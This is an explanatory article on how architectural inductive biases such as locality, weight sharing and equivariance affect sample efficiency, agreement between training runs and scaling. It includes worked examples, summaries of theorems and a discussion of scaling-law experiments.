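# Inductive bias in neural network architectures: sample efficiency, agreement between training runs, and interpretable concepts

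## What is an inductive bias, and how does an architecture carry one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. During training, an algorithm compares the function's outputs with the correct outputs for a set of examples, and changes the weights a little at a time until the two roughly match. The goal is nearly always to get good answers on inputs outside that set, but the examples alone don't determine those answers. They also depend on the learner's inductive bias, which is anything other than the training data that leads a learner to one solution rather than another.

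A network's architecture is one source of inductive bias. Before training begins, a designer chooses which units connect to which and which connections share the same weight. A well-chosen architecture can reduce the number of examples a network needs. It is less clear whether it also leads separate training runs to the same internal structure, or makes that structure easier for people to interpret.

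### Why the data never settle the answer

An unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Arithmetic on these numbers wraps round at 19, as a clock's does at 12. The rule maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it map 0 to?

Most people would say 0, on the strength of the rule $f_1(x) = x$. But Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, from which the puzzle comes, offer a rival:

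$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ fits the observations, and it maps 0 to 9. Exactly $19^{16}$ rules, about 288 quintillion, fit the three points. They divide evenly among the 19 possible answers at 0, with $19^{15}$ rules for each. The observations therefore rule out a vast number of rules without narrowing down the answer at 0.

$f_1$ seems simpler than $f_2$, but the size of its hypothesis class can't explain why. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a given architecture (or any other learner) can represent. A learner with a small class is less likely to match the examples by luck, and the straight lines here form a small class, with 361 members. But $f_2$ also belongs to a class of 361, the cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$ and leave the last two coefficients free. That class seems contrived, but its size can't be the reason,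 since the class of lines is just as small. Preferring low powers of $x$ doesn't work in general either. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, it fails badly on the rule "round down to the nearest ten", which most people would also call simple.

Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner that goes beyond its examples must have some basis for choosing among the generalisations that fit them. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) describe this basis, the inductive bias, as whatever lets an algorithm rank one solution above another independently of the observed data. Mathematically, the bias can be treated as a prior over functions, a weighting that favours some of the functions that fit the examples over others.

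### What "no free lunch" does and does not imply

*The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learning algorithms by their expected error on inputs outside the training set. It shows that for any two algorithms, loosely speaking, there are as many target rules on which the first has the lower error as there are on which the second does.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a no-free-lunch example small enough to check by hand. Someone gets oatmeal for breakfast three days in a row and tries to predict each morning, from the previous days, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method, sensible or not, makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. Averaged over all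 eight histories, each method does as well as a coin toss.

So no learner beats chance on every problem, and every learner has an inductive bias. Some algorithms can still be better than others in practice. The average gives equal weight to every history, including those in which the past carries no information about the future, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the equal weighting is a tool of proof and not a claim about the world. He warns, though, that pointing out that real problems are not spread evenly does not by itself show which algorithm suits them. That depends on how well the algorithm's bias matches the problems it meets.

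The theorems also don't show that each problem needs its own learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that real data sets are highly compressible, whereas nearly all of the data sets in Wolpert's average are not. One bias can evidently work for very different kinds of data. The team reshaped spreadsheet data into images and fed it to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised well enough for the team to prove that they did, even though the data had no spatial structure.

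An inductive bias that helps on one task can hurt on another. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned the simple non-linear functions inside a standard language-model architecture to suit one task at a time. The tuned versions learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster, but many did worse than the standard design when moved to a different algorithmic task. These are toy tasks, and the gains on ordinary text were smaller and carried over better, so the results show a limit to the standard design's universality more than they justify a new architecture for each problem.

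### Where a network's biases come from

Architecture is only one source of inductive bias. The initial weights are another, because training moves in small steps. A large network that starts from small weights tends to finish at a nearby solution whose weights are also small. Carefully chosen initial weights can also provide some of the bias that an architecture would otherwise provide.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also affects what a network learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used each of three optimisers to train the same small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit data set, one after another. From the same starting weights, the network trained with an optimiser that accounts for how the weights affect each other ended with internal activity in fewer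 dimensions and forgot less of the earlier tasks. In experiments on financial time series, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that the optimiser determined which function the network learned even where test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

The loss, the quantity that training minimises, can also introduce an inductive bias. For example, it can include a penalty on large weights, which favours some solutions regardless of the data. Data augmentation introduces a bias by training the network on transformed copies of the examples, so that it learns a symmetry that isn't built in. This bias comes from a person's decision about which changes leave the label the same, such as moving a photograph of a cat three pixels to the left.

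These sources differ in strength. A hard prior excludes functions from the hypothesis class regardless of the evidence, while a soft prior only disfavours them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of polynomials $\sum_j w_j x^j$. Allowing only powers up to the second is a hard prior. A soft prior allows powers up to the fifteenth but adds a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ to the loss, with $\gamma > 1$, so that the coefficients of higher powers are penalised more heavily. If the data lie on a line, the penalty favours a linear fit. If the data curve, the model can still use higher powers when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the added penalty.

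In Wilson's three test problems, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both the short polynomial and the unpenalised long one at every training set size. Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Curves in one variable are close to the most favourable case for that argument, because a good penalty is easy to write down. The same method does exist for images, where one starts with an unrestricted network and penalises each departure from convolutional structure.

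### Three architectures and what each assumes

In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. Any input can interact with any other, and each weight is used for only one connection. Battaglia and colleagues call the resulting bias "very weak". The layout of an image plays no role, so a fully connected network would learn a task just as easily if the pixels of every photograph were scrambled in the same way.

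A convolutional network builds in two assumptions, locality and weight sharing. Locality means that each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input. Weight sharing means that the network applies the same small grid of learned weights, called the kernel, at many positions. Both suit photographs, because nearby pixels vary together far more than distant ones do and the statistics of a picture are much the same throughout. Further layers draw on larger areas of the image, so a deep convolutional network can still respond to large objects.

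The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, treats its input as a collection of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Its central operation is self-attention. A self-attention layer computes three vectors from each token's features, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using the same weight matrices for every token. For each token $i$, it compares the query with the key of every token $j$ by computing the score $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. It then converts these scores into positive fractions that sum to one and outputs the average of the values weighted by those fractions. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) describes this as message passing between all pairs of tokens, where the strength of each message depends on the tokens' content.

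A transformer therefore keeps weight sharing but drops the built-in preference for neighbours. Self-attention alone ignores token order, so shuffling the tokens just shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers supply the order by adding a position embedding, a vector that marks each token's place. Other design choices usually reintroduce some locality. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) observe in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* that the standard Vision Transformer cuts a picture into 16×16 patches and processes the 256 pixels of each patch together from the start. Hand-designed position embeddings also tend to give neighbouring patches similar vectors. The team removed both sources of locality by making each pixel a token and learning the position embeddings from scratch.

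The three architectures can be roughly ranked by how closely their inductive biases match the structure of images. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) rates the inductive bias of a convolutional network as high, a Vision Transformer as medium and a multilayer perceptron as low. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the quality of what they learned followed the same order under every augmentation scheme tried. Locality would, however, be a poor assumption for a spreadsheet whose columns are in arbitrary order.

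### Equivariance, checked by hand

Weight sharing has a consequence with a precise definition. A function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the output does not change, $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms (equivariance) but leaves its energy unchanged (invariance).

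This example applies a convolution to a signal of four pixels, $x = (5, 1, 0, 2)$. Each output is the pixel at the same position plus twice the pixel to its right, and the last pixel's right-hand neighbour is the first.

- The original signal gives $(5+2,\ 1+0,\ 0+4,\ 2+10) = (7, 1, 4, 12)$.
- Shifting the signal one place to the right gives $(2, 5, 1, 0)$, and the layer turns that into $(2+10,\ 5+2,\ 1+0,\ 0+4) = (12, 7, 1, 4)$.

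The second output is the first one shifted one place to the right, so the layer passes. The four values in each output add up to 24, and that sum is an invariant.

The layer loses equivariance if its weights are no longer shared. If the first output gives its own pixel a weight of 3 and the other three outputs keep their weights, the original signal gives $(17, 1, 4, 12)$ and the shifted one gives $(16, 7, 1, 4)$, where equivariance would require $(12, 17, 1, 4)$. The sums no longer agree either, at 34 and 28. The layer is still local, since each output depends on two adjacent pixels, so locality is not sufficient for equivariance. *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients* (2023) shows that a linear layer is equivariant to shifts if and only if each weight depends only on the relative position of input and output. A kernel as wide as the whole image meets that condition,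 so locality is not necessary either.

Researchers can test the assumptions of locality and weight sharing separately because a network can build in one without the other. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, compare a convolutional network with a locally connected one, which takes the same windows as input but has a separate kernel at each position. With $P$ positions, the locally connected network has $P$ times as many weights, and in general it is invariant to shifts only if training makes all its kernels equal.

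A network designed to be equivariant may not be fully equivariant in practice. Many convolutional networks discard some outputs between layers to reduce computation. In the example, keeping only the first and third outputs leaves $(7, 4)$ for the original signal and $(12, 1)$ for the shifted one, and these are not shifts of each other. Wilson cites measurements in which trained vision transformers were more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks because of this kind of sampling artefact.

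Whether an operation preserves a symmetry also depends on which symmetry it is. Applying the non-linear function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each pixel separately preserves shift symmetry, but applying it to each component of an arrow can break rotation symmetry. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of the arrow $(1, 1)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating it by 180 degrees gives $(-1, -1)$, which ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$. This is why networks for molecules need purpose-built layers.

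### Counting the weights

A single layer that maps a 32×32 image to another 32×32 image shows how much the two restrictions remove. Each image has 1,024 pixels. Ignoring edges and offsets:

| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,024 outputs × 1,024 inputs | 1,048,576 |
| Locally connected, 3×3 patches | 1,024 outputs × 9 inputs | 9,216 |
| Convolutional, 3×3 kernel | 9 weights for all outputs | 9 |

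Locality divides the number of weights by about 114, and weight sharing divides what is left by 1,024. Every convolution is a locally connected layer whose kernels are all equal, and every locally connected layer is a fully connected layer in which more than 99% of the weights are zero. A fully connected layer could therefore in principle learn the weights of a convolution, but *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) judges that training is very unlikely to find such a solution unless the architecture enforces it.

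The number of weights in a network only roughly predicts how many examples it needs, but theorists have proved that several kinds of symmetric model need fewer examples.

### Bias, variance and agreement between runs

Suppose someone draws many training sets of the same size from the same source, and trains a network on each of them several times, changing the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as initial weights and data order. At any given input the predictions will scatter. For squared error, the average error splits into parts:

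$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \underbrace{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{seed}}}_{\text{variance}} + \text{noise}$$

In this formula, "bias" has a narrower meaning than in "inductive bias" and refers to the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Noise is randomness in the data that no learner can predict. Variance is the scatter of predictions around their average, and *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) divides it in two. $V_{\text{data}}$ measures how much the prediction, averaged over seeds, varies between training sets. $V_{\text{seed}}$ measures how much predictions vary between seeds on the same training set.

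The formula links the amount of data needed to how closely training runs agree, at least in their outputs. A restrictive architecture leaves fewer functions that fit the examples, which usually reduces both kinds of variance. If the restriction also excludes the true function, the bias term grows, and more data will not remove it.

The puzzle with 19 numbers shows the same trade-off. Of the polynomials up to the third power, 19 pass through the three observed points, and each gives a different answer at 0. Two runs that each pick one of these at random will agree about 0 one time in 19. A fourth observation leaves only one polynomial. A learner restricted to straight lines needs only two observations, and every run gives the same answer. But if the true rule is $f_2$, every run of this learner answers 0 after those three observations, though the right answer is 9.

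## Why does a good prior reduce the number of examples needed?

In the puzzle with 19 numbers, a learner restricted to straight lines needed two observations to settle on an answer, while a learner that also allowed cubics needed four. Learning theorists call this kind of count sample complexity. The sample complexity of a learning method is the smallest number of training examples $n$ with which it reaches an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

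$$N(\varepsilon, \delta) = \min\{\, n : \Pr[\text{error} \le \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta \,\}$$

The probability covers the randomness in both drawing the examples and training. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, 99 out of 100 training runs, each with a fresh training set, must get at most 5% of answers wrong. The number of examples needed depends on the training algorithm as well as the architecture, and several proofs below rely on that.

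### The orbit argument

Some transformations of an input do not change its label. For example, rotating an aerial photograph of a field by 90 degrees does not change which crop grows there. A group is a set of transformations that includes the combination of any two members and the reverse of each one. The four quarter turns (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) form a group $G$ of size $|G| = 4$. The orbit of an image is the set of images that these turns produce from it, and every image belongs to exactly one orbit.

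The argument for a saving then runs as follows:

1. If labels do not change under the group, all the images in an orbit have the same label.
2. An invariant model gives the same output for all of them, whatever its weights are.
3. One labelled example therefore settles the model's answer for up to $|G|$ images.
4. The model has to learn one answer per orbit instead of one per image. If every orbit is full, there are $|G|$ times fewer orbits than images.

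Building in invariance to a group $G$ of transformations divides the sample complexity of a learner that only memorises by $|G|$. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely images. A memoriser needs about 3,000 random draws to see 95% of them. If the images form 250 orbits of four under $G$, an invariant memoriser needs only one image from each orbit, so about 750 draws are enough to cover 95% of the orbits.

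Real networks do more than memorise, and building in a symmetry can reduce the number of examples they need by less than a factor of $|G|$. Some orbits are short. For example, a centred disc looks the same after every quarter turn, so there are no separate copies to merge. Other transformations barely change the input. An unconstrained model that has learned one photograph will usually also recognise a copy shifted by one pixel, so building in that shift saves few examples. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) describes an earlier theorem in which the gap between training and test error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{|G|}$. That is usually equivalent to having $|G|$ times as many examples, but the theorem assumes that the transformations change the inputs drastically.

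Transformed inputs may also never occur. If all the photographs are upright, an unconstrained model does not need to learn about sideways ones. Bigger groups do not always help more, even when the symmetry is real. Behboodi and Cesa experimented on digits and photographs that they randomly rotated and reflected in 64 ways. The gap seemed smallest for medium-sized groups rather than the largest, although they call the trend unclear.

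### Why gradient descent cannot tell rotated problems apart

The orbit argument doesn't establish a minimum number of examples that an unconstrained network needs. Such a minimum is hard to prove because a fully connected network could learn the weights of a convolution with an ideal training algorithm. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) avoids this difficulty by relying on a property of the training algorithms used in practice.

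An image with $d$ pixels is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, with one axis per pixel. Rotating that space is much more drastic than turning the picture, because it mixes the values of different pixels and usually leaves something that looks like noise. Yet a fully connected network trained by gradient descent learns the rotated images exactly as well as the originals. The reason lies in the first layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$:

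- Suppose a second person rotates every training and test image, replacing $x$ with $Ux$, and starts from the weights $WU^\top$.
- Undoing a rotation restores the original, so $WU^\top U x = Wx$. The first layer gives the same outputs as before, and so do all the later layers.
- The errors are therefore the same too, and the second person's weight update is the first person's update multiplied by $U^\top$. The two networks still match after the update, and after every later one.
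- Random starting weights from a normal distribution have no preferred direction, so $WU^\top$ is as likely a starting point as $W$. The second person can start from ordinary random weights and expect the same results.

This holds at any depth and width. Momentum, a penalty on squared weights and changes to the learning rate make no difference either.

Suppose each image has $d$ pixels, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the sign of that pixel. A learning method that is unaffected by rotations of the input space can use a new image only through its inner products with the training images. With fewer than $d/2$ training images, at least half of new images have their non-zero pixel in a position that no training image used. Their inner products are all zero, so the method can only guess their labels, and it is wrong on at least a quarter of all new images. A network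 that applies one shared weight to every pixel and adds up the results can learn the task from a single example.

The gap is much wider in Li and colleagues' main task. The input is $2d$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the label indicates which half has the larger sum of squares. A two-layer convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that depends on the target error but not on $d$. Any method unaffected by rotating the data needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to get its error below a certain fixed level.

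The $d^2$ comes from counting rotations. The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so rotating the task changes only the labelling rule. A method that learns the original rule from $n$ examples must therefore also learn every rotated rule from $n$ examples. Specifying a rotation in $d$ dimensions takes $d(d-1)/2$ numbers, and each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information, so identifying the right rule takes on the order of $d^2$ labels.

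This result does not cover Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Because of this scaling, rotating the input space changes what the network learns, although reordering the pixels still does not. For such methods, Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap. In their task, a row of $d$ pixels contains two lit ones, and the network must tell whether they are adjacent or have one dark pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to bring its expected error down to 25%, or 100 examples for 1,000 pixels. A convolutional network can reach perfect accuracy with 99% probability from nine examples, however long the row is.

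### Separating locality from weight sharing

A convolutional network has both locality and weight sharing, and these theorems do not show how much each contributes. Li and colleagues' main task also requires comparing two halves of the input, whereas the content of a photograph usually depends on something local that can appear anywhere. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) studies a task closer to that. Each image consists of $k$ patches of $d$ pixels. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ covers the whole image.

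With $k = 100$ and $d = 25$, the image could be a 50×50 picture cut into 5×5 squares. The bounds below omit constants, logarithms and a shared factor of $\sigma^2$.

| Network | Examples needed | For $k = 100$, $d = 25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least $k^2 d$ | 250,000 |
| Locally connected | at least $kd$, at most $k(k+d)$ | 2,500 to 12,500 |
| Convolutional | at most $k + d$ | 125 |

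Locality therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 20 (250,000 compared with 12,500), and weight sharing reduces it by another factor of at least 20 (2,500 compared with 125).

The formulas follow from what each network has to learn. A fully connected network must learn the pattern separately for each of the $k$ positions, and only one example in $k$ shows it at any given position. Its architecture also doesn't specify where the patches are, so it must search $kd$ dimensions for each position. Multiplying $k$ by $kd$ gives $k^2d$. A locally connected network still learns $k$ separate patterns, but each has only $d$ dimensions, which gives $kd$. (One statement of this bound in the paper has $k^2d$, but the abstract and the proof give $kd$.) A convolutional network uses all the examples to learn one pattern of $d$ dimensions, which suggests that it needs about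 $d$ examples. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra $k$ in their bound to the way they analyse gradient descent. Without that extra $k$, locality and weight sharing would each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 100.

These figures show how the requirements grow, not how many examples would be needed in practice. The formal theorems that compare fully connected with locally connected networks require $\sigma^2$ to be no more than about $1/k$. At that limit, which is 0.01 here, the fully connected figure falls from 250,000 to a few thousand. The theorems also guarantee success for the locally connected network only with at least $80k\ln(kd)$ examples, or about 62,600 here. The formal bounds therefore establish a gap between the two networks only when the patches are much larger than in this example.

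The three networks in this comparison have about $k^2d$, $kd$ and $d$ weights, but there is evidence that having fewer weights is not a general explanation for why some networks need fewer examples. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained both kinds of network at many sizes on CIFAR-10, and the convolutional ones were clearly more accurate regardless of the number of weights.

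### Locality without sharing, and sharing without symmetry

Weight sharing helps in Lahoti and colleagues' task because the pattern moves, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz constructed a task in which its position is fixed. The input is a string of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends only on $s$ consecutive values at an unknown position, for instance on their product. When $s$ is about $\log n$, gradient descent can train a convolutional network of reasonable size to solve the task in a reasonable number of steps. The same result holds for a locally connected network, because the core of the proof doesn't depend on weight sharing. Only one position matters, so applying the same kernel at the others doesn't help.

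A fully connected network gets stuck at the start of training because its random initial weights treat all input positions alike. Nothing distinguishes $s$ consecutive values from any other set of $s$ values, and with $n = 100$ and $s = 7$ there are about 16 billion such sets. The more sets there are, the smaller the first gradient, and only an enormous network could make up for it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz calculate that gradient over all possible inputs, so the obstacle is computation rather than sample complexity, and more examples would not help.

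Weight sharing can also help without producing equivariance, at least in theoretical bounds. Behboodi and Cesa studied networks with one hidden layer that average their outputs over positions. With high probability, test error exceeds training error by no more than

$$\frac{2\,b\,M_1 M_2}{\sqrt{m}} + \text{a term that depends only on } m \text{ and the confidence level}$$

where $m$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the largest size of an input, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ limit the size of the weights in the two layers. Convolution satisfies this bound, but so do other kinds of weight sharing. Suppose every output uses the same set of weights but assigns them to the pixels in its own scrambled order. That layer is generally not equivariant to shifts, yet the same bound applies. The condition is that, for each output, the vectors that say where each weight goes must be orthogonal and of unit length.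 Other sharing schemes can break this condition and lose the benefit.

Local filters shrink the first term further, multiplying it by $\sqrt{O/|G|}$, where $O$ is the largest number of windows that any one pixel falls in. With 3×3 windows at $|G| = 1{,}024$ positions, $O$ is 9, so the term shrinks as much as it would with 114 times as many examples. Locality reduced the weight count of a 32×32 layer by the same factor of 114.

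None of this requires symmetry in the data. But the bound limits only the gap between training and test error, and a scrambled layer could have a small gap and still fit photographs badly. Behboodi and Cesa accept that equivariance has a further advantage when the task is symmetric.

### Measuring what a symmetry is worth

Theorists have derived the $|G|$-fold saving for some simpler kinds of model, but not for ordinary networks trained with Adam. In an exploratory study, *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tried to measure the saving for these networks. The inputs were points on a flat ring, and the labels alternated with angle to form $n$ petals, so rotating the pattern by $360/n$ degrees left it unchanged. The group size $|G|$ was therefore $n$, and Adly varied it from 1 to 12. A random 5% of the labels were wrong.

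Every model used the same small network with 1,185 weights. The invariant model applied it to all $n$ rotated copies of a point and averaged the outputs. The unconstrained model applied it once. A wrong-group control also averaged over $n$ copies, but rotated them by 0.7 times the correct angle. This control uses as much computation as the invariant model, so it tests whether any constraint of that strength would help. Adly doubled the training set size from 50 up to 6,400 and recorded the smallest size at which at least three of five seeds reached 80% accuracy.

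| Petals | Invariant | Unconstrained | Wrong group | Saving from the correct symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 | none |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 4× |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 | 8× |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8× |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached | 16× |

With one or two petals, all the models needed the same number of examples. An $n$-fold saving would give a slope of 1 when the saving and $n$ are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Adly estimated a slope of 1.28, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 2.05. A penalty on large weights, which Adly set to restrict the network about as much as the averaging does, did not reduce the number of examples needed.

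The slope is fragile, as Adly acknowledges. The interval was calculated as if the counts in the table were exact, although each is based on five seeds. In a smaller replication with new seeds and a somewhat different training procedure, the saving at 12 petals was only twofold. The slope there was 0.47, and an interval that also allowed for variation between seeds ran from −0.63 to 1.72. A rerun with more closely spaced training set sizes gave a slope of −0.82, with an interval too wide to determine even its sign. The replication's slope also fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the accuracy target rose from 70% to 85%. Adly chose this measure of the saving only after seeing the first results, and did not preregister the design.

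The wrong-group result is better supported. From three petals up, the wrong group needed at least four times as many examples as the unconstrained model, or never reached the target. Adly's summary calls the wrong symmetry worse than no constraint, but the interval it cites, 0.79 to 3.26, compares the wrong group with the correct one. The slope for the wrong group against the unconstrained model is −0.77, and its interval includes zero, but a slope measures only whether the disadvantage grows with $n$. On this task, a constraint saved examples only when it matched the symmetry of the labels.

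Adly also tested data augmentation. A network that trained on all the rotated copies but was given only one copy at test time never reached the target with three or more petals. When it also averaged over the copies at test time, its results were identical to the invariant model's, because the two were then doing the same computation. The invariant model needed less data but not less computation, since it processes $n$ copies of every example. If it needs $n$ times fewer examples, training takes about the same total computation.

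### What the theorems assume

In Lahoti and colleagues' task, each image contains one pattern, which never changes size and always fits exactly into a patch whose borders are built into the network. A cat in a photograph can cross any border, appear at any size and share the picture with other cats. The task's background is independent noise, but a network can learn from the background of a photograph, where grass, for example, makes a cow more likely.

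The proof of the $d^2$ gap uses inputs with no structure. In photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together, which affects the inner products that a fully connected network can use, so it need not do as badly as it does on noise. Convolutional networks still did consistently better when Li and colleagues trained both kinds of network to judge which of two colour channels was stronger in CIFAR-10 photographs.

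Exact symmetry is also rare outside physics. Shifting a photograph usually doesn't change its label, but the sky tends to be at the top, and a 6 turned upside down is a 9. A prior that treats position or orientation as irrelevant can therefore reduce accuracy.

Most of the proofs are for networks with one hidden layer. When Behboodi and Cesa extend their bound to $L$ hidden layers, the main term grows by a factor of $|G|^{(L-1)/2}$, which is 64 for a group of 64 transformations and three hidden layers. They doubt that bounds of this kind explain much about deep networks. The theorems are also about the number of examples needed to reach a fixed error, so they do not show whether a large network with plenty of data still benefits from the prior.

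## Does the saving last as data and compute grow?

To find out whether a prior still helps a large network with plenty of data, researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a curve to their errors. Over wide ranges the curve is usually close to a power law:

$$L(C) = \frac{F}{C^{\gamma}}$$

Here $L$ is the error on held-out examples, $C$ is the computation used in training, $F$ is a constant, and the power $\gamma$ is the scaling exponent. Similar laws often hold with the number of examples or the number of weights in place of $C$.

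### Head start, constant factor or better exponent

An architectural prior can change $F$, $\gamma$ or both. Suppose an unconstrained model has error $C^{-1/4}$ and a model with a prior has error $0.5\,C^{-\gamma}$. At $C = 1$ the prior halves the error for any $\gamma$, but at larger $C$ the reduction depends on $\gamma$.

| Compute $C$ | Unconstrained | Prior, $\gamma = 1/8$ | Prior, $\gamma = 1/4$ | Prior, $\gamma = 1/2$ |
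|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 65,536 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

With $\gamma = 1/8$, the prior reduces error only until $C = 256$, where the unconstrained model matches it. Beyond that, the unconstrained model has lower error. With $\gamma = 1/4$, the prior halves the error at every scale. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the prior's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 32.

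A constant factor can still save a lot of computation. When the exponent is 1/4, halving the error takes $2^4 = 16$ times as much computation, so at any scale the unconstrained model needs 16 times as much to match the model with the $\gamma = 1/4$ prior.

All three outcomes have supporters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, describe a constant-factor saving as the common view in scaling research, but argue from their own experiments that the exponent improves. The best-known argument that the head start vanishes is older and draws on the history of AI.

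### The bitter lesson and a reply

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that make use of more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Its examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built their understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first. But in the long run, Sutton writes, this approach "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and as computation got cheaper, search and learning at scale overtook it.

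Sutton lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things that designers should not build in. But he also says that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and counts them as a success for general methods. So his essay doesn't settle how much built-in structure is too much.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people designed convolutional networks to handle objects that can appear anywhere in the frame. He estimates that making a network learn this from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He also thinks that people still contribute their knowledge, but now through data sets, labels and the choice of architecture. Because chips are improving more slowly than before, he argues for comparing solutions by everything they require, including human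 ingenuity and electricity.

Neither essay measures a scaling curve. Measuring one requires training models with and without a prior across a wide range of budgets, while keeping the rest of the design as similar as possible.

### A constant factor in rigid-body prediction

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues did this for simulated physics in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2025). Three to ten solid objects fall and collide. The network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments, as meshes of small triangles, and predicts where every corner of the triangles will be at a third. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene doesn't change the physics, as long as the direction of gravity changes with it.

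The unconstrained model was a standard transformer with one token per triangle. The equivariant one was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has the same overall design but stores part of its internal activity in 16-number objects that can represent points, directions and rotations. Its layers are built so that when the scene rotates, these objects transform to match. Both models ignored token order, kept each object rigid, and restricted half of their attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) to triangles of the same object. Because the unconstrained model also had this built-in structure, the experiment isolates the effect of geometric symmetry fairly well.

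The team varied the training budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), and tried several model sizes at each budget. With practically unlimited data, the best achievable losses followed these fitted laws:

$$L_{\text{unconstrained}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant model had about half the loss of the unconstrained model throughout. With a scaling exponent of 0.268, the unconstrained model would need roughly 13 times as much computation to halve its loss and match the equivariant model.

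The equivariant model has a slightly lower exponent, and on the fitted curves its advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. If extrapolated, the curves would cross near $10^{27}$ FLOPs. This extrapolation is unreliable because the 95% intervals for the exponents overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267) and the crossing is eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. The results are consistent with either a constant advantage or a slowly declining one.

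In a separate experiment, the team fixed the budget at $10^{18}$ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion, so models with less data repeated the same examples more often. The equivariant model's lead widened substantially as data became scarce, as the theorems suggest, but data augmentation closed this gap when training ran for thousands of epochs (passes through the training set). When the models saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead. Augmentation therefore gave the same saving in data as equivariance, but not the same saving in computation.

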